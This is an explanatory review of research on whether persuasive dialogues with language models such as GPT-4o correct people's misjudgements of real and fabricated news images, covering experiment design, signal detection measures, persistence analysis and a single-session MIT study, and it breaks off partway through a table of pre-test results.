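# Can conversations with a language model correct mistaken judgements about whether news images are authentic?

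## Why people misjudge news images and what a conversation might change

People who follow the news online often have to decide whether a picture shows what its caption claims. Some mistake fabricated pictures for real ones or dismiss real ones as fabricated. Researchers have begun to test whether a conversation with a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, can correct these mistakes. In a typical experiment, a participant sees an image with a headline or caption and judges whether the news item is real or fake (an authenticity judgement). The participant then has a persuasive dialogue, exchanging several messages with a model that the researchers have instructed to argue for the correct answer, and judges the item again.

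Conversations with a language model correct many mistaken judgements about news images when the model has the right answer, but nobody has shown that they make people better at judging new images alone. In the single-session experiment in *Can dialogues with AI systems help humans better discern visual misinformation?* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2025), accuracy rose from about 60% to 90% on the items discussed but was back at 60% on new ones. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2026) repeated the sessions over a month and found an average gain of 21 percentage points with the model's help (for example, from 60% to 81%), but no gain on new items. Both experiments used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, on items it had already classified correctly. Wrong answers mislead people. When participants in *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information*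 (He, Horne and Nevo, 2026) checked political headlines with the newer GPT-5.1, their trust in the headlines followed the model's answers even when those answers were wrong.

### How news images mislead

A picture can mislead because a generative model produced it, because somebody edited it, or because somebody attached a false caption to a genuine photograph. Dufour, Pathak and colleagues (2024), in *AMMeBa*, built a typology of this sort from a survey of 135,838 English-language fact-checks. They group AI generation and editing together as content manipulations, since both alter or invent what the pixels show. One of their examples is a flooded subway with a digitally added shark. Context manipulations, in their terms, pair a picture with a false statement about when or where somebody took it, whom it shows or what was going on. A photograph of the Marina Bay Sands resort in Singapore,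 for instance, circulated as a picture of a hotel in Nakuru, Kenya. (They also have a category for images that merely carry a false written claim, which matters less here.)

After protests in France on 17 October 2026, a picture of an elderly couple supposedly stripped to their underwear by robbers shocked many social media users. Theodosiou (2026) reports in *Image of elderly couple robbed during Paris protests is AI-generated* that detection tools identified it as synthetic. Edited images can be harder to classify. Lead Stories' *AI Enhanced Picture of Fairford Suspects NOT An Original Photograph* (2026) concerns a sharp picture of suspects under arrest near a British air base, which somebody had probably made by running a blurry photograph through an AI tool. A person who called that picture real would be partly right, but a forced choice between "real" and "fake" doesn't allow for a partly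 right answer. As for false captions, EDMO's *FIFA World Cup 2026* (2026), a monthly report from a European network of fact-checkers, lists out-of-context images and videos among the widespread falsehoods of June 2026, including some that purported to show protests in Albania against a property development by Jared Kushner.

False captions take almost no effort to make, and for years they were the most common way to mislead people with images. Dufour and colleagues found that context manipulations still made up most misleading images when their data collection ended in November 2023, while AI-generated images had been rare until that spring. *Image, Tell me your story!* (2024), a study of images that fact-checkers had verified, likewise reports that out-of-context pictures were consistently the most common type. AI content now takes up a substantial part of fact-checkers' work. EDMO (2026)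 counted it in 211 of 1,253 articles (17%) in February 2026 and in 210 of 1,361 (15%) in June. Those totals cover disinformation of every kind, including claims with no picture, so they do not show whether AI images have overtaken false captions. They also depend on what fact-checkers choose to check.

The evidence available to correct a mistaken judgement depends on the type of manipulation. An AI-generated picture may contain visible flaws such as malformed hands or inconsistent shadows. A genuine photograph with a false caption usually has no such flaws, so exposing the false caption requires finding out where the photograph came from.

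### Doubting a genuine picture

People can also mistake real images for fakes, and this has become easier as they learn that convincing fakes exist. In December 2026 some viewers seemed to have reason to suspect a photograph of the US congressman Ro Khanna watching football with his father, because it carried an AI watermark. Lead Stories' *AI Watermark in Ro Khanna Football Photo Was Caused by Privacy Blurring* (2026) explains that the watermark came from an edit to protect the family's privacy, and that a version without AI later became available. Detection tools can make the same mistake. The British fact-checking charity Full Fact (2026) found that Google's detector had flagged five images from politicians as "made or edited" with AI, although the people who posted them said otherwise. Google then updated the tool. Real images can also seem fake because the event they show is odd. Many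 participants in Rani and colleagues' single-session experiment initially thought a real picture of Donald Trump at McDonald's was fake.

General suspicion therefore does not solve the problem. A person who answers "fake" to every item in a set that is half real catches every fabrication but rejects every genuine picture, and scores 50%. Researchers want to improve discernment, the ability to tell true items from false ones, which is distinct from a general tendency to believe or doubt.

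The two news-image experiments test only some of these misjudgements. In the month-long experiment, Rani and colleagues drew their items from MiRAGeNews, a collection of 12,500 image-caption pairs, some from real news and some AI-generated. Each participant discussed two real and two fabricated items per session. The single-session experiment used eight items, a mix of implausible true stories and credible fabrications. Both experiments test belief in fabrications and doubt about genuine pictures, but they mainly use AI-generated pairs alongside real ones. Neither set out to test real photographs with false captions, which were long the most common type in fact-checks, and a conversation that works on synthetic images may not work as well on those.

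### Why a picture makes a headline more believable

People tend to place particular trust in visual evidence, and a picture can make a claim more believable without proving it. Rani and colleagues review earlier psychology experiments in which photographs that provided no evidence for trivia statements still made them seem truer. Adding images to news headlines also made them seem more accurate, whether they were true or false, apparently because a picture makes the subject feel familiar and the claim plausible.

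Guo, Zhong and Hu (2025), in *People are more susceptible to misinformation with realistic AI-synthesized images*, asked which properties of AI images are associated with belief. They preregistered the experiment, meaning they filed their plan in advance. Their final sample was 212 US residents from Prolific, a platform that supplies paid research participants. The experiment used 40 headline-image pairs, of which twenty combined real photographs with true headlines. For the other twenty, the researchers took photograph-like pictures made with the image generator Midjourney and wrote false headlines to fit them. All the items concerned animals, accidents, natural disasters or strange phenomena, because prior attitudes to political or health news might have outweighed the effect of the picture.

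Participants first saw each image without its headline and rated how surprising and how realistic it was. The headline then appeared, and they rated how much evidence the image gave for it. In a separate round, they saw each image with its headline again and rated their belief in the headline from 0 (definitely false) to 10 (definitely true). The other scales also ran from 0 to 10.

Realism and evidence both predicted belief in the false headlines. Each extra point of realism was associated with 0.36 points more belief, and each extra point of evidence with 0.29, so an image that scored three points higher on both would be associated with almost two points more belief. Surprisingness made no detectable difference. Participants were poor at telling false headlines from true ones, with average belief of 4.14 for false headlines and 4.81 for true ones.

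These are correlations between ratings given by the same person. The researchers did not randomly assign more and less realistic pictures to the same headline, so a headline that suited a realistic picture may have been more credible for other reasons. It helps somewhat that participants rated realism before they saw the headline, because believing the headline could not have made the picture seem more realistic. But a person already inclined to believe a headline may have rated its picture as good evidence for that reason.

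Looking carefully at a news image may offer a little protection against false headlines. In the main experiment by Guo and colleagues, participants rated the images before rating their belief in the headlines. A further 150 people rated only their belief. Their belief in false headlines averaged 4.41, against 4.14 in the main experiment, while belief in true headlines hardly differed. This pattern is consistent with better discernment among people who rated the images first. But the difference is only about a quarter of a point on an eleven-point scale, it only just reached statistical significance (p = .041), and the two samples were recruited separately. The researchers call the finding preliminary. Scores on a standard test of analytical thinking did not predict discernment. Digital literacy was associated with better discernment, and a tendency towards conspiracy beliefs was associated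 with worse discernment.

### What a correction has to overcome

Guo and colleagues then showed participants each false headline again, without its image and next to a label stating that it was false. Average belief fell from 4.14 to 2.13, and the realism of the original picture no longer made a detectable difference. This static correction, a fixed text that does not respond to the reader, sets a demanding standard for more elaborate corrections. Part of the fall may be compliance, because the instructions told participants to answer based on the information they had just received. The experiment also did not test whether seeing a convincing image again would revive the belief.

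Some of the original belief remained after the correction. For every extra point of initial belief, the final belief was 0.17 points higher, so a person who started at 9 would end about one point above a person who started at 3. This resembles the continued influence effect, in which a false claim keeps affecting people's reasoning after they receive a correction. In the research that Rani and colleagues review, a retraction alone often fails to remove this influence, and a correction works better when it gives people a coherent alternative explanation to replace the false claim. For a news image, that explanation might cover where the photograph came from and how it got its caption.

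Repetition also makes a statement seem more accurate, because familiar statements are easier to process. Knowing the facts does not reliably prevent this illusory truth effect. A false caption gains credibility just by appearing in one feed after another, and even a fact-check or a conversation normally has to repeat the claim to dispute it.

### How a language model takes part

A conversation can respond to the reason a person gives for their judgement, which a label cannot do. In the month-long experiment, the participant first judges an item "real" or "fake" and rates their confidence from 0 to 100%. The system passes these answers to GPT-4o, which accepts images as well as text. GPT-4o examines the picture for signs of AI generation and combines this with web reports from a Google search on the headline to decide whether the item is authentic. It then acknowledges the participant's reasoning,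 presents the evidence, and tries to correct a mistaken judgement or reinforce a correct one. After up to nine rounds of conversation, the participant judges the item again.

Suppose a participant thinks an AI-generated picture of a street clash is real because the police uniforms look right. A warning label would not address that reason. The model can agree that the uniforms are plausible, point to a distorted hand in the crowd, and add that a search found no report of a clash in that city on that day. If the participant objects that local papers may have missed it, the model can respond to that objection in its next message.

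When Rani and colleagues tested their prompts, GPT-4o classified far more items correctly with the image and search results than with the image alone. Search matters even more when a genuine photograph has a false caption, because the image itself contains no signs of fakery. But a search on the headline may miss the photograph's origin if the original appeared with very different wording.

The model can reach a wrong verdict by misreading a shadow or finding no coverage of a real event, and it will then argue for that verdict just as fluently. Rani and colleagues reduced this risk as far as they could by discarding the 6 of their 55 items that the system had misclassified. People who ask a chatbot about an image they have just come across cannot screen out its mistakes this way.

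### What counts as success

Such a conversation could have several effects, and evidence for one is not evidence for the others. The most modest effect is to correct a single judgement, so that a person who thought the image of the street clash was real now calls it fake. Researchers can measure this within minutes by asking about the same image before and after the conversation.

A correction may also last. Retention means that the person still holds the corrected belief about that item at a later session. Guo and colleagues brought their participants back after about a week, but asked them what the correction had said, not what they now believed. This doesn't measure retention, because a person can remember that a fact-checker called a picture fake and still believe it is real.

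The most ambitious outcome is transfer, meaning that after discussing some items, the person judges new ones better without help. A test of transfer measures unassisted accuracy on unseen items. There is no strong reason to expect transfer to follow from the other two outcomes. A participant who changes an answer because the model found no news report of the clash has learned something about that clash, but will find the next picture just as hard to judge unless they also pick up the habit of searching or learn which flaws to look for.

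The model's convenience may even hinder transfer. Overreliance means deferring to a system's output even when it is wrong. Explanations do not reliably prevent it and, according to work reviewed by Rani and colleagues, can make it worse, because an answer with reasons attached looks more authoritative. The image experiments removed misclassified items, so the model was meant to be right every time. A participant who copied its verdict would therefore have scored the same as one who weighed its evidence carefully, so the accuracy figures cannot be used to measure how much overreliance occurred.

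## How the experiments are designed and how belief change is measured

The conclusions we can draw from comparing ratings before and after a conversation depend on which items people rate, when they rate them, and whether another group rates the same items without the conversation.

### The order of events

Participants rate each item on the same scale before and after the conversation. Rani and colleagues asked for a real-or-fake choice and a confidence rating, while He and colleagues asked how far people trusted a headline, on a five-point scale. Experiments on conspiracy beliefs usually measure how confident people are, from 0 to 100, that a statement is true. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, an experiment on policy attitudes, also repeats its questions, following recent methodological advice in political science. People's initial beliefs differ widely, and comparing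 each person's answers before and after the conversation keeps those differences from hiding its effect.

The participant may then judge some new images without the model. A later session can repeat the cycle with new images, show earlier ones again, or do both.

| Comparison | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Second rating of an item minus first rating of the same item | Immediate correction |
| New items judged alone after the conversation, minus first ratings in the same session | Transfer within a session |
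| First ratings in a later session minus first ratings in the opening session | Transfer that lasts between sessions |
| Rating of a discussed item at a later session minus its first rating | Retention |

The main results of the month-long experiment concern immediate correction and transfer. Rani and colleagues also repeated two items from the previous session, but excluded them from their calculation of accuracy on new items.

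The way the rated statement is produced can distort the measured change in belief. In experiments on conspiracy beliefs, participants typically describe a theory in their own words and list their evidence, and a model turns this into the statement they rate. Writing out the evidence might shift the first rating. The statement may also contain that evidence, so a lower second rating might mean the participant has given up one argument but still believes the theory. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026), in *Just the Facts*, tested both possibilities with GPT-4. Belief fell by 10.9 points under the usual procedure, by 10.3 when people gave their first rating before listing their evidence, and by 13.3 when the statement left the evidence out. Neither variant differed detectably from the usual procedure.

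News-image experiments avoid these problems because every participant rates a fixed item. But someone who switches from "real" to "fake" may have changed their mind about the picture, the headline or both, and a single answer doesn't show which.

### What a comparison group rules out

If belief falls between the first rating and the second, the cause may be the conversation or chance. Ratings are a little unstable, so a person who answers 85 today might answer 75 tomorrow without having learned anything. If researchers admit only people with high first ratings, they include some who happened to rate high that day, and the group's average falls at the second rating through regression to the mean.

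*Just the Facts* analysed only people who rated their theory at 50 or above, so regression to the mean could have lowered their ratings even if the conversations had no effect. In their second experiment, Costello and colleagues therefore gave some participants a control conversation about firefighters, the American medical system, or cats and dogs. Belief fell by 1.4 points in this group, compared with 14.6 points among people who discussed their theory with GPT-5.2. Regression to the mean can therefore account for very little of the larger fall.

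It also distorts average accuracy less in the image experiments, which count every item whether or not the participant judged it correctly at first. It becomes a problem again when an analysis counts only the initial mistakes. A participant who guesses at random both times will "correct" about half of their mistakes without any help. They will also change about half of their correct answers to wrong ones, but a count of corrected mistakes leaves those out.

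Participants in a control conversation also spend time and attention chatting with an AI and give the same second rating, so none of these can explain a difference between the groups. This comparison does not show that the conversation was necessary, since any relevant information might have worked as well. Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, therefore added a static correction, giving one group a list of 15 facts with sources. They ran their experiments after the July 2024 attempt to assassinate Donald Trump and the September 2025 killing of the activist Charlie Kirk. If belief falls further after a conversation than after reading such a list, the conversation has an effect beyond that of the list.

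That addition might come from the back-and-forth or just from tailoring the response to the person's reasons. In *Just the Facts*, some participants received a single message tailored to their reasons, with no chance to reply. Comparing that group with the conversation group isolates the effect of the back-and-forth.

The most useful comparison for transfer is with people who do the same task without AI, because practice may improve their judgement of later items and tiredness may worsen it. In the month-long experiment, participants always judged the new items last, in a session of about 40 minutes. Rani and colleagues name fatigue as a possible reason for poor results at that point, but they had no comparison group that could have measured it. In *Specific media literacy tips improve AI-generated visual misinformation discernment*, Guo, Swire-Thompson and Hu (2025) tested written tips rather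 than conversations, but they had a control group of 338 participants who rated the same 40 headline-image pairs without reading any tips.

The control task has to resemble the treatment closely. Several evaluations of Bad News, an online game that teaches players about manipulation by having them practise it, had the control group play Tetris for the same length of time. Seabrooke, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2025), in *Re-examining the bad news game*, object that Tetris players see no misinformation, so the comparison mixes the effect of the training with that of exposure to misinformation. They would prefer a control group that sees the same material without the lessons. In a study of conversations about news images, the control group could look at the same pictures for the same length of time and then rate them again.

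He and colleagues used each participant's first rating as the control instead of a separate control group. Seeing a headline a second time might by itself change how much people trust it, but trust rose for true headlines and fell for false ones, which repetition alone would not normally cause.

The wish to please the researcher is harder to rule out. A control conversation about cats does not rule it out, because only participants who have spent ten minutes hearing that a picture is fake can easily guess which answer the researcher hopes for. In *Just the Facts*, Costello and colleagues told some participants in advance that GPT-4 would try to change their minds. If people were lowering their ratings to be helpful, knowing the aim should have led to a larger drop. Belief fell by 9.1 points in this group and 10.9 in the standard one, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But the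 warning might also have made people resist, and the two reactions could have cancelled out. The experiment could also reliably detect only differences of about six or seven points.

In the paper on the two shootings, Costello and colleagues cite earlier work finding that this kind of compliance is not a meaningful problem in anonymous online experiments. They also think participants are unlikely to remember after a month or two what the researchers wanted. Ratings from a later session are therefore less likely to reflect compliance than those taken just after the conversation, and they also show whether the change lasts.

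### Different items and missing people

An experiment on transfer has to use different images before and after the conversation, since people would otherwise remember the answers. But if the later images are easier or harder, scores may change for that reason alone. Researchers usually handle this by counterbalancing, in which half the participants see set A first and the other half see set B first. Any difference in difficulty then cancels out when the two groups are averaged.

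An earlier study of Bad News with 1,002 people in India did not counterbalance its headline sets. Everybody rated one set before playing and another afterwards, and they were markedly better at telling true from false the second time. This design could not show whether participants had learned from the game or the second set was easier to judge. Seabrooke and colleagues ran a similar experiment with 150 Indian participants, counterbalanced the sets, and found no improvement. Their result does not prove that easier headlines caused the original gain, because participants who saw the sets in the original order did not improve either, and the new experiment was smaller and used headlines that were by then several years old.

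Rani and colleagues distributed their 49 items across the sessions of the month-long experiment and drew each participant's items at random. Random draws even out difficulty between participants, but they do so between weeks only if every week draws on the same pool or on pools of equal difficulty. Otherwise, a week with more convincing fabrications would look like a decline in people's skills.

Researchers can reduce the problem by testing items in advance. *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment* (2023) used 20 true and 20 false headlines, picked from 317 political stories after a pretest and balanced on familiarity, perceived partisanship, sensationalism and how likely people were to believe them, among other things. Familiarity needs particular care. According to Seabrooke and colleagues, the true headlines in the first evaluation of the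 game Bad News had received so much coverage that people already rated them near the top of the scale, which made it impossible to measure the game's effect properly.

Participants who drop out can also bias the result. Random assignment makes two groups alike at the start, but if stubborn participants leave a conversation that irritates them, those who remain will be easier to persuade. In the Trump experiment, 32 people left during the debunking conversation or soon after it, compared with three in the control conversation and none in the group that read the fact list. Costello and colleagues kept those people in the analysis and used their first rating as their second, assuming that their beliefs had not changed.

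The researchers also calculated Lee bounds, a stricter check that discards the most extreme results from the group that lost fewer people until both groups have lost the same share. Trimming from each end of the scale in turn gives the lowest and highest plausible effects. For belief in the participant's own theory, the effect relative to the control conversation held up under this check, but the advantage over the fact list did not clearly hold up once the researchers allowed for sampling error.

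Of the 105 people who joined the month-long experiment, 28 dropped out, and Rani and colleagues excluded another 10 for failing attention checks. They analysed only the remaining 67, so a change in accuracy between weeks cannot come from a change in who took part. But the results may not apply to people who drop out, who may be less patient or less interested in the subject than those who complete three sessions in a month.

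### Measuring a change in belief

The simplest measure is accuracy, the share of judgements that are correct. It ignores confidence. Someone who goes from 95% to 55% sure that a fabricated picture is real has become much less confident, but both answers count as wrong.

A rating scale captures that movement:

belief change = post − pre

Here "pre" is the rating before the conversation and "post" is the rating after it, so a fall in belief gives a negative number. Papers on debunking often reverse the sign and report a "reduction". If people choose between real and fake and rate their confidence separately, the researcher must first combine the two answers into one scale. Otherwise a person who goes from 80% sure that a picture is real to 80% sure that it is fake would seem unchanged.

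With a control group, researchers can subtract one group's average change from the other's. In *Just the Facts* this gives 14.6 − 1.4 = 13.2 points of reduction. A regression usually gives a more precise estimate:

post = b₀ + b₁ × treatment + b₂ × pre + error

Treatment equals 1 for people who had the conversation and 0 for the control group. The coefficient b₁ is the expected difference in the second rating between a treated person and a control person who started at the same level. Some papers use belief change as the outcome instead, but this makes no difference to b₁. Subtracting the first rating from both sides gives:

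post − pre = b₀ + b₁ × treatment + (b₂ − 1) × pre + error

In the Trump experiment, b₁ was −6.95, meaning that people who had discussed their theory with Gemini 1.5 Pro, a 2024 Google model, ended up about seven points less confident in the theory than people in the control conversation. Rani and colleagues used a related regression on accuracy, with a separate baseline for each participant. They coded each answer as 1 if correct and 0 if not, so their coefficients are differences in percentage points.

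To compare experiments that use different scales, researchers divide the effect by a standard deviation, which measures how widely ratings are spread. The result is a standardised effect size, often written d:

d = difference in means ÷ standard deviation

The standardised effect size depends on which standard deviation researchers divide by. In the GPT-4 experiment in *Just the Facts*, the standard deviation in the standard group was 15.6 points before the conversation and 24.6 after it. Costello and colleagues divided the 10.9-point fall by the average of these (20.1) to get 0.54. Dividing by the pre-conversation figure would have given 0.70. That figure is small because the analysis included only people in the upper half of the scale, which limited how much their ratings could differ. For the later experiment with GPT-5.2, the researchers compared the conversation with the control group,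 divided by the standard deviation before treatment, and got 0.88. This is far larger than 0.54, but the effects are closer in points, at 13.2 for GPT-5.2 and 10.9 for GPT-4.

An average also doesn't show how the change is distributed. A fall of 15 points could mean that everybody became slightly less sure or that a quarter of the group abandoned the belief. So Costello and colleagues also counted the people who moved from above 50, the midpoint of the scale, to below it. In the GPT-5.2 experiment, 23.1% of those who started above 50 did so after the conversation, compared with 1.5% in the control group. This measure is easy to understand but crude, because it counts a move from 52 to 48 as a conversion but not a move from 95 to 55.

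### Telling better judgement from more suspicion

None of these measures can separate better discernment from general suspicion if the test contains only fabrications. Higham, Modirrousta-Galian and Seabrooke (2024), in *Mean rating difference scores are poor measures of discernment*, review the alternatives. A common one uses both kinds of item:

discernment = mean rating of true items − mean rating of false items

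In the experiment by Guo, Swire-Thompson and Hu, people who had read tips about AI-generated images gave false headlines an average belief rating of 3.62 out of 10, against 4.35 in the control group. They also gave true headlines a lower rating, 4.40 against 4.90. Discernment, the difference between the average ratings for true and false headlines, was 0.78 with the tips and 0.55 without them. The tips improved discernment, but they lowered belief in true headlines by about two thirds as much as belief in false ones.

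Higham and colleagues also have a low opinion of this difference score. They prefer measures from signal detection theory, which researchers first developed to study the senses. The theory assumes that every item seems true to a person to some degree. True items seem truer on average than false ones, but the two kinds overlap. The person answers "real" whenever an item seems true enough to pass a threshold. Better judgement means less overlap between the two kinds, whereas greater suspicion means a higher threshold.

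Two proportions are enough to separate these. In *Cognitive load and individual differences as drivers of health-related misinformation*, a hit is a true item that the person judges to be true, and a false alarm is a false item that the person judges to be true. With the same definitions, the formulas are:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

c = −0.5 × [z(hit rate) + z(false alarm rate)]

The function z converts a proportion into standard deviations on a normal curve, so z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(16%) is about −1. Sensitivity, d′, is the distance between the average impressions that true and false items make. The criterion, c, is the position of the threshold. *Neural excitability and sensory input determine intensity perception*, an experiment on how people tell strong stimuli from weak ones, uses both of the same formulas. For true and false statements, a positive c means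 a tendency to answer "false" and a negative c means a tendency to answer "true", as *Prevalence of neuromyths among psychology students* explains for statements about the brain.

The numbers in the next table are invented. A group judges 100 real and 100 fabricated news images. It then attends a training session that only makes people warier, and judges another 200 images of equal difficulty. The last two columns show the results if the session makes people slightly or much warier.

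| | Before | Slightly warier | Much warier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real items judged real (hit rate) | 84% | 69% | 50% |
| Fabricated items judged real (false alarm rate) | 50% | 31% | 16% |
| Accuracy on fabricated items | 50% | 69% | 84% |
| Accuracy on all items | 67% | 69% | 67% |
| Hit rate minus false alarm rate (points) | 34 | 38 | 34 |
| d′ | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| c | −0.50 | 0.00 | 0.50 |

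If a session makes a group much warier, the group may reject 34 percentage points more of the fabrications and also 34 points more of the genuine pictures. In this example d′, which measures how well the group tells the two apart, is unchanged, but a researcher who tested only fabrications would report that the session raised accuracy from 50% to 84%.

The slightly warier group shows the weakness of difference scores. If "real" counts as 1 and "fake" as 0, the mean rating of true items minus the mean rating of false ones equals the hit rate minus the false alarm rate. This difference rises from 34 to 38 points, and overall accuracy rises by two points, because the threshold has moved to a better place, although nobody has become better at telling real from fake. Accuracy on a balanced set is a reasonable measure for large effects, since a threshold shift of this size produces only a small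 gain, but a gain of a few points might reflect only a change in suspicion.

Ratings on a longer scale contain more information than yes-or-no answers. Seabrooke and colleagues first count only the highest rating as "true" and calculate the hit rate and the false alarm rate. They repeat this with each lower rating as the threshold and plot the pairs of rates as a curve, the receiver operating characteristic. The area under the curve is 0.5 for someone who cannot tell true from false and 1 for someone who rates every true item above every false one. Higham and colleagues recommend this area as a measure of discernment. In the counterbalanced test of Bad News, it was 0.73 before the game and 0.72 after.

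The research on Bad News resembles the invented example. Early studies reported that players rated false posts as less reliable after the game. *Mixed News about the Bad News Game* used this curve and found that the game made people more inclined to call posts false, but had little if any effect on their ability to separate true from false. Other researchers had reached a similar conclusion earlier by re-analysing five experiments. A shift in the criterion doesn't show whether the posts seemed less true to the players or the players just started to give lower ratings for the same impression.

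### What four items can show

Each phase of the month-long experiment had four items, so a participant's accuracy could only be 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100%, and a single misclick lowered it by 25 percentage points.

If such items are equally hard, someone who judges 75% of them correctly over the long run has a 42% chance of scoring exactly 75% on four items, a 32% chance of a perfect score, and a 26% chance of scoring 50% or less. If the same person judges four more items two weeks later with no change in skill, the second score will differ from the first about two times in three. An individual's rise from 50% to 75% between sessions is therefore almost no evidence that their skill has improved.

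Averages across participants are much steadier than individual scores. With 67 people, there are up to 268 judgements in a phase, so an average of around 60% is accurate to within about six points either way. The difference between two such averages is uncertain by about eight points. A 21-point gain is clearly visible, but a real improvement of four or five points in unassisted accuracy could easily go undetected.

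Signal detection measures are even less reliable with so few items. A person who judges two real items can only have a hit rate of 0%, 50% or 100%, and z is infinite at 0% and 100%. *Weighing votes in human-machine collaboration for hazard recognition* (2022), which studies judgements of hazardous scenes, uses a standard correction that replaces a rate of 0 with 0.5/n and a rate of 1 with (n − 0.5)/n, where n is the number of trials. With two items, the corrected rates are 25% and 75%. A participant who makes no mistakes on two real and two fabricated items then gets a d′ of 1.35, while one who makes no mistakes on 20 of each gets 3.92, only because the test is longer. Guo, Swire-Thompson and Hu warn that even their 40 items may have been too few for a reliable d′, and point to studies that used 140 or 400. With four items per phase, it makes more sense to pool the participants and report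 accuracy on real and fabricated items separately, as Rani and colleagues did for unassisted judgements.

### Whether a change lasts

The most direct test of whether the effect lasts compares the randomly assigned groups again at the later session, using the same regression with the follow-up rating as the outcome. If people who had the conversation still believe the false claim less than the control group does, the conversation caused the difference, provided that the people who returned are comparable in both groups. This comparison has less statistical power because part of the effect will have faded and some participants will have dropped out, so an experiment large enough to detect the immediate effect may be too small to detect what remains.

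Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025), in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, used a second method, the persistence analysis. Write t₀ for the rating before the conversation, t₁ for the rating just after it and t₂ for the rating at follow-up. The regression is then:

t₂ − t₀ = b₀ + b₁ × (t₁ − t₀) + b₂ × t₀ + error

The coefficient b₁ is meant to be the fraction of the immediate change that remains at follow-up. If b₁ is 1, a person whose rating dropped 20 points should still be 20 points down then, other things equal. If b₁ is 0, the size of the immediate drop is unrelated to the later rating.

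Lin and colleagues tested both methods on simulated data in which some of the effect always persisted. Across 400 combinations of settings, the comparison of groups detected an effect at follow-up in 41% and the persistence analysis in 85%. In their experiment on the 2024 US presidential election, b₁ for candidate preference was 0.34, so about a third of the immediate change remained more than a month later. It fell to 0.25 when they assumed that everyone who did not return had reverted to their original view. The estimate from the comparison of groups was similar, at 26% of the original effect, but was not statistically distinguishable from zero.

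The more sensitive analysis is correlational, as Lin and colleagues acknowledge, because researchers can randomly assign who has a conversation but not how much people change their minds during it. Someone whose rating drops sharply may already have been doubting the belief and might have abandoned it within the month anyway. Lin and colleagues consider such confounding very unlikely, since only about eight minutes separate the first two ratings, and a confounder would have to affect the second and third ratings but not the first.

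Unstable ratings are a more ordinary problem. Suppose nobody's belief changes, and the three ratings differ only because people place the slider slightly differently each time. A person whose first rating happened to be too high will give a lower one after the conversation and at follow-up, so the drop will seem to have lasted. Controlling for the first rating does not fully remove this error. If stable differences between people make up 80% of the variation in ratings and chance makes up 20% (invented figures again), b₁ is 0.8 ÷ (0.8 + 0.8 + 0.2), or 0.44. The simulations by Lin and colleagues do not cover this case, because in them every difference between the first two ratings is a real change. A positive b₁ is therefore weak evidence that the effect of a conversation has lasted, unless a comparison of the randomised groups also shows a lasting effect.

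The two methods gave different results in the follow-up to the Kirk experiment. A month later, Costello and colleagues asked returning participants about other conspiracy theories, so the follow-up tested whether the effect spread to other beliefs more than whether it lasted. People who had been through the debunking conversation with Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 3.3 points lower on general conspiracy beliefs than the control groups, which just reached significance (p = .044). When the researchers gave more weight to returning participants who resembled those who had not come back, the difference shrank to 2.3 points and was no longer significant. In the persistence analysis, 19% of the immediate change carried over (p < .001), and the weighting hardly altered this result. Costello and colleagues call the persistence results only suggestive.

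## The single-session experiment on news images

Rani and colleagues at the MIT Media Lab released the first of their two experiments in April 2025. An earlier study had found that conversations with a chatbot lower people's belief in conspiracy theories. Rani's team wanted to know whether the chatbot had only persuaded people about the theory they discussed or had taught them to recognise false claims in general.

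### What the participants did

The researchers put together eight news items whose plausibility was a poor guide to their authenticity. Some were authentic but seemed unlikely, such as the picture of Donald Trump at McDonald's, and the others were fabricated but looked credible. Each of the 80 participants discussed four of the eight items, chosen at random.

For each item, participants reported whether they had seen the story before and rated how far they believed it. They then had three rounds of conversation with GPT-4o and rated the item again. After finishing all four, they judged four unseen items with no help from the model. (Rani and colleagues report 1,310 exchanges, although 80 people with four items and three rounds each would produce only 960. The total may include the messages in which people gave their ratings.)

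### How the researchers built the system

The system ran a Google search on the headline and passed the results to GPT-4o together with the image. GPT-4o used this material differently depending on its prompt, the written instructions that come before the conversation. The researchers compared three prompts.

The first asked GPT-4o to act as a "news forensic expert" and look for ten artefacts, the visible flaws that image generators leave behind, including asymmetric irises, irregular teeth, inconsistent lighting and "weird hands". The list comes almost word for word from *Can ChatGPT Detect DeepFakes?* (Jia, Lyu and colleagues, 2024), which used it to examine pictures of single faces. It suits news images less well, because pictures of scenes such as a flooded street or a distant crowd show few faces in enough detail to check.

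Asking a model to look for flaws also risks making it judge real images to be fake. When Jia and colleagues asked GPT-4V, an earlier OpenAI model, whether faces contained signs of synthesis, it identified between 86% and 90% of the unaltered AI-generated ones but recognised only 51% of the real ones as real. Many of its mistakes involved real people with an unusual feature, such as a rare hair colour. A model could make the same mistake with news images that are strange but genuine.

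The researchers adapted the second prompt, which was about persuasion, from the conspiracy study. In it, they told GPT-4o how strongly the participant believed the item, from 0 to 100, and asked for a reply in simple language that would persuade the participant of the truth. The wording was a little muddled, because it began with an instruction to stop people believing a "false" item, although some items were true. The third prompt combined the other two. In a longer version that Rani and colleagues used for the month-long experiment, the goal is to align the person's belief with the "ground truth", whether that is real or fake.

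Neither the persuasion prompt nor this longer version includes the correct answer. The system fills in only the headline, the image and the participant's rating. GPT-4o therefore had to judge whether each item was real, and the researchers needed to know how often it would be wrong.

### The pre-test

They tried each prompt with four sets of information: search results and the image, search results alone, the image without a search, and the headline with neither. For each combination they recorded how often GPT-4o was right and how often it refused to answer.

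Rani and colleagues later wrote that they had used eight items for this test, but the percentages don't fit. Eight items can only give multiples of 12.5%, whereas the results include 71.43% and 78.57%, which are 10 and 11 out of 14. Apart from some loose rounding, the other percentages fit fourteen judgements as well. GPT-4o may have judged fourteen items, or seven items twice. Converted into counts out of 14, the results are:

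| Information given to GPT-4o | Artefact prompt | Persuasion prompt | Combined prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search results and image | 10 right, 1 wrong, 3 refused | 10 right, 2 wrong, 2 refused | 14 right |
| Search results, no image | 11 right, 3 refused | 11 right, 1 wrong, 2 refused | 11 right, 1 wrong, 2 refused |
| Image, no search | 5 right, 2 wrong, 7 refused | Inconsistent figures | 6 right, 5 wrong, 3 refused |
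| Headline only | 1 wrong, 13 refused | 1 wrong, 13 refused | 4 wrong, 10 refused |

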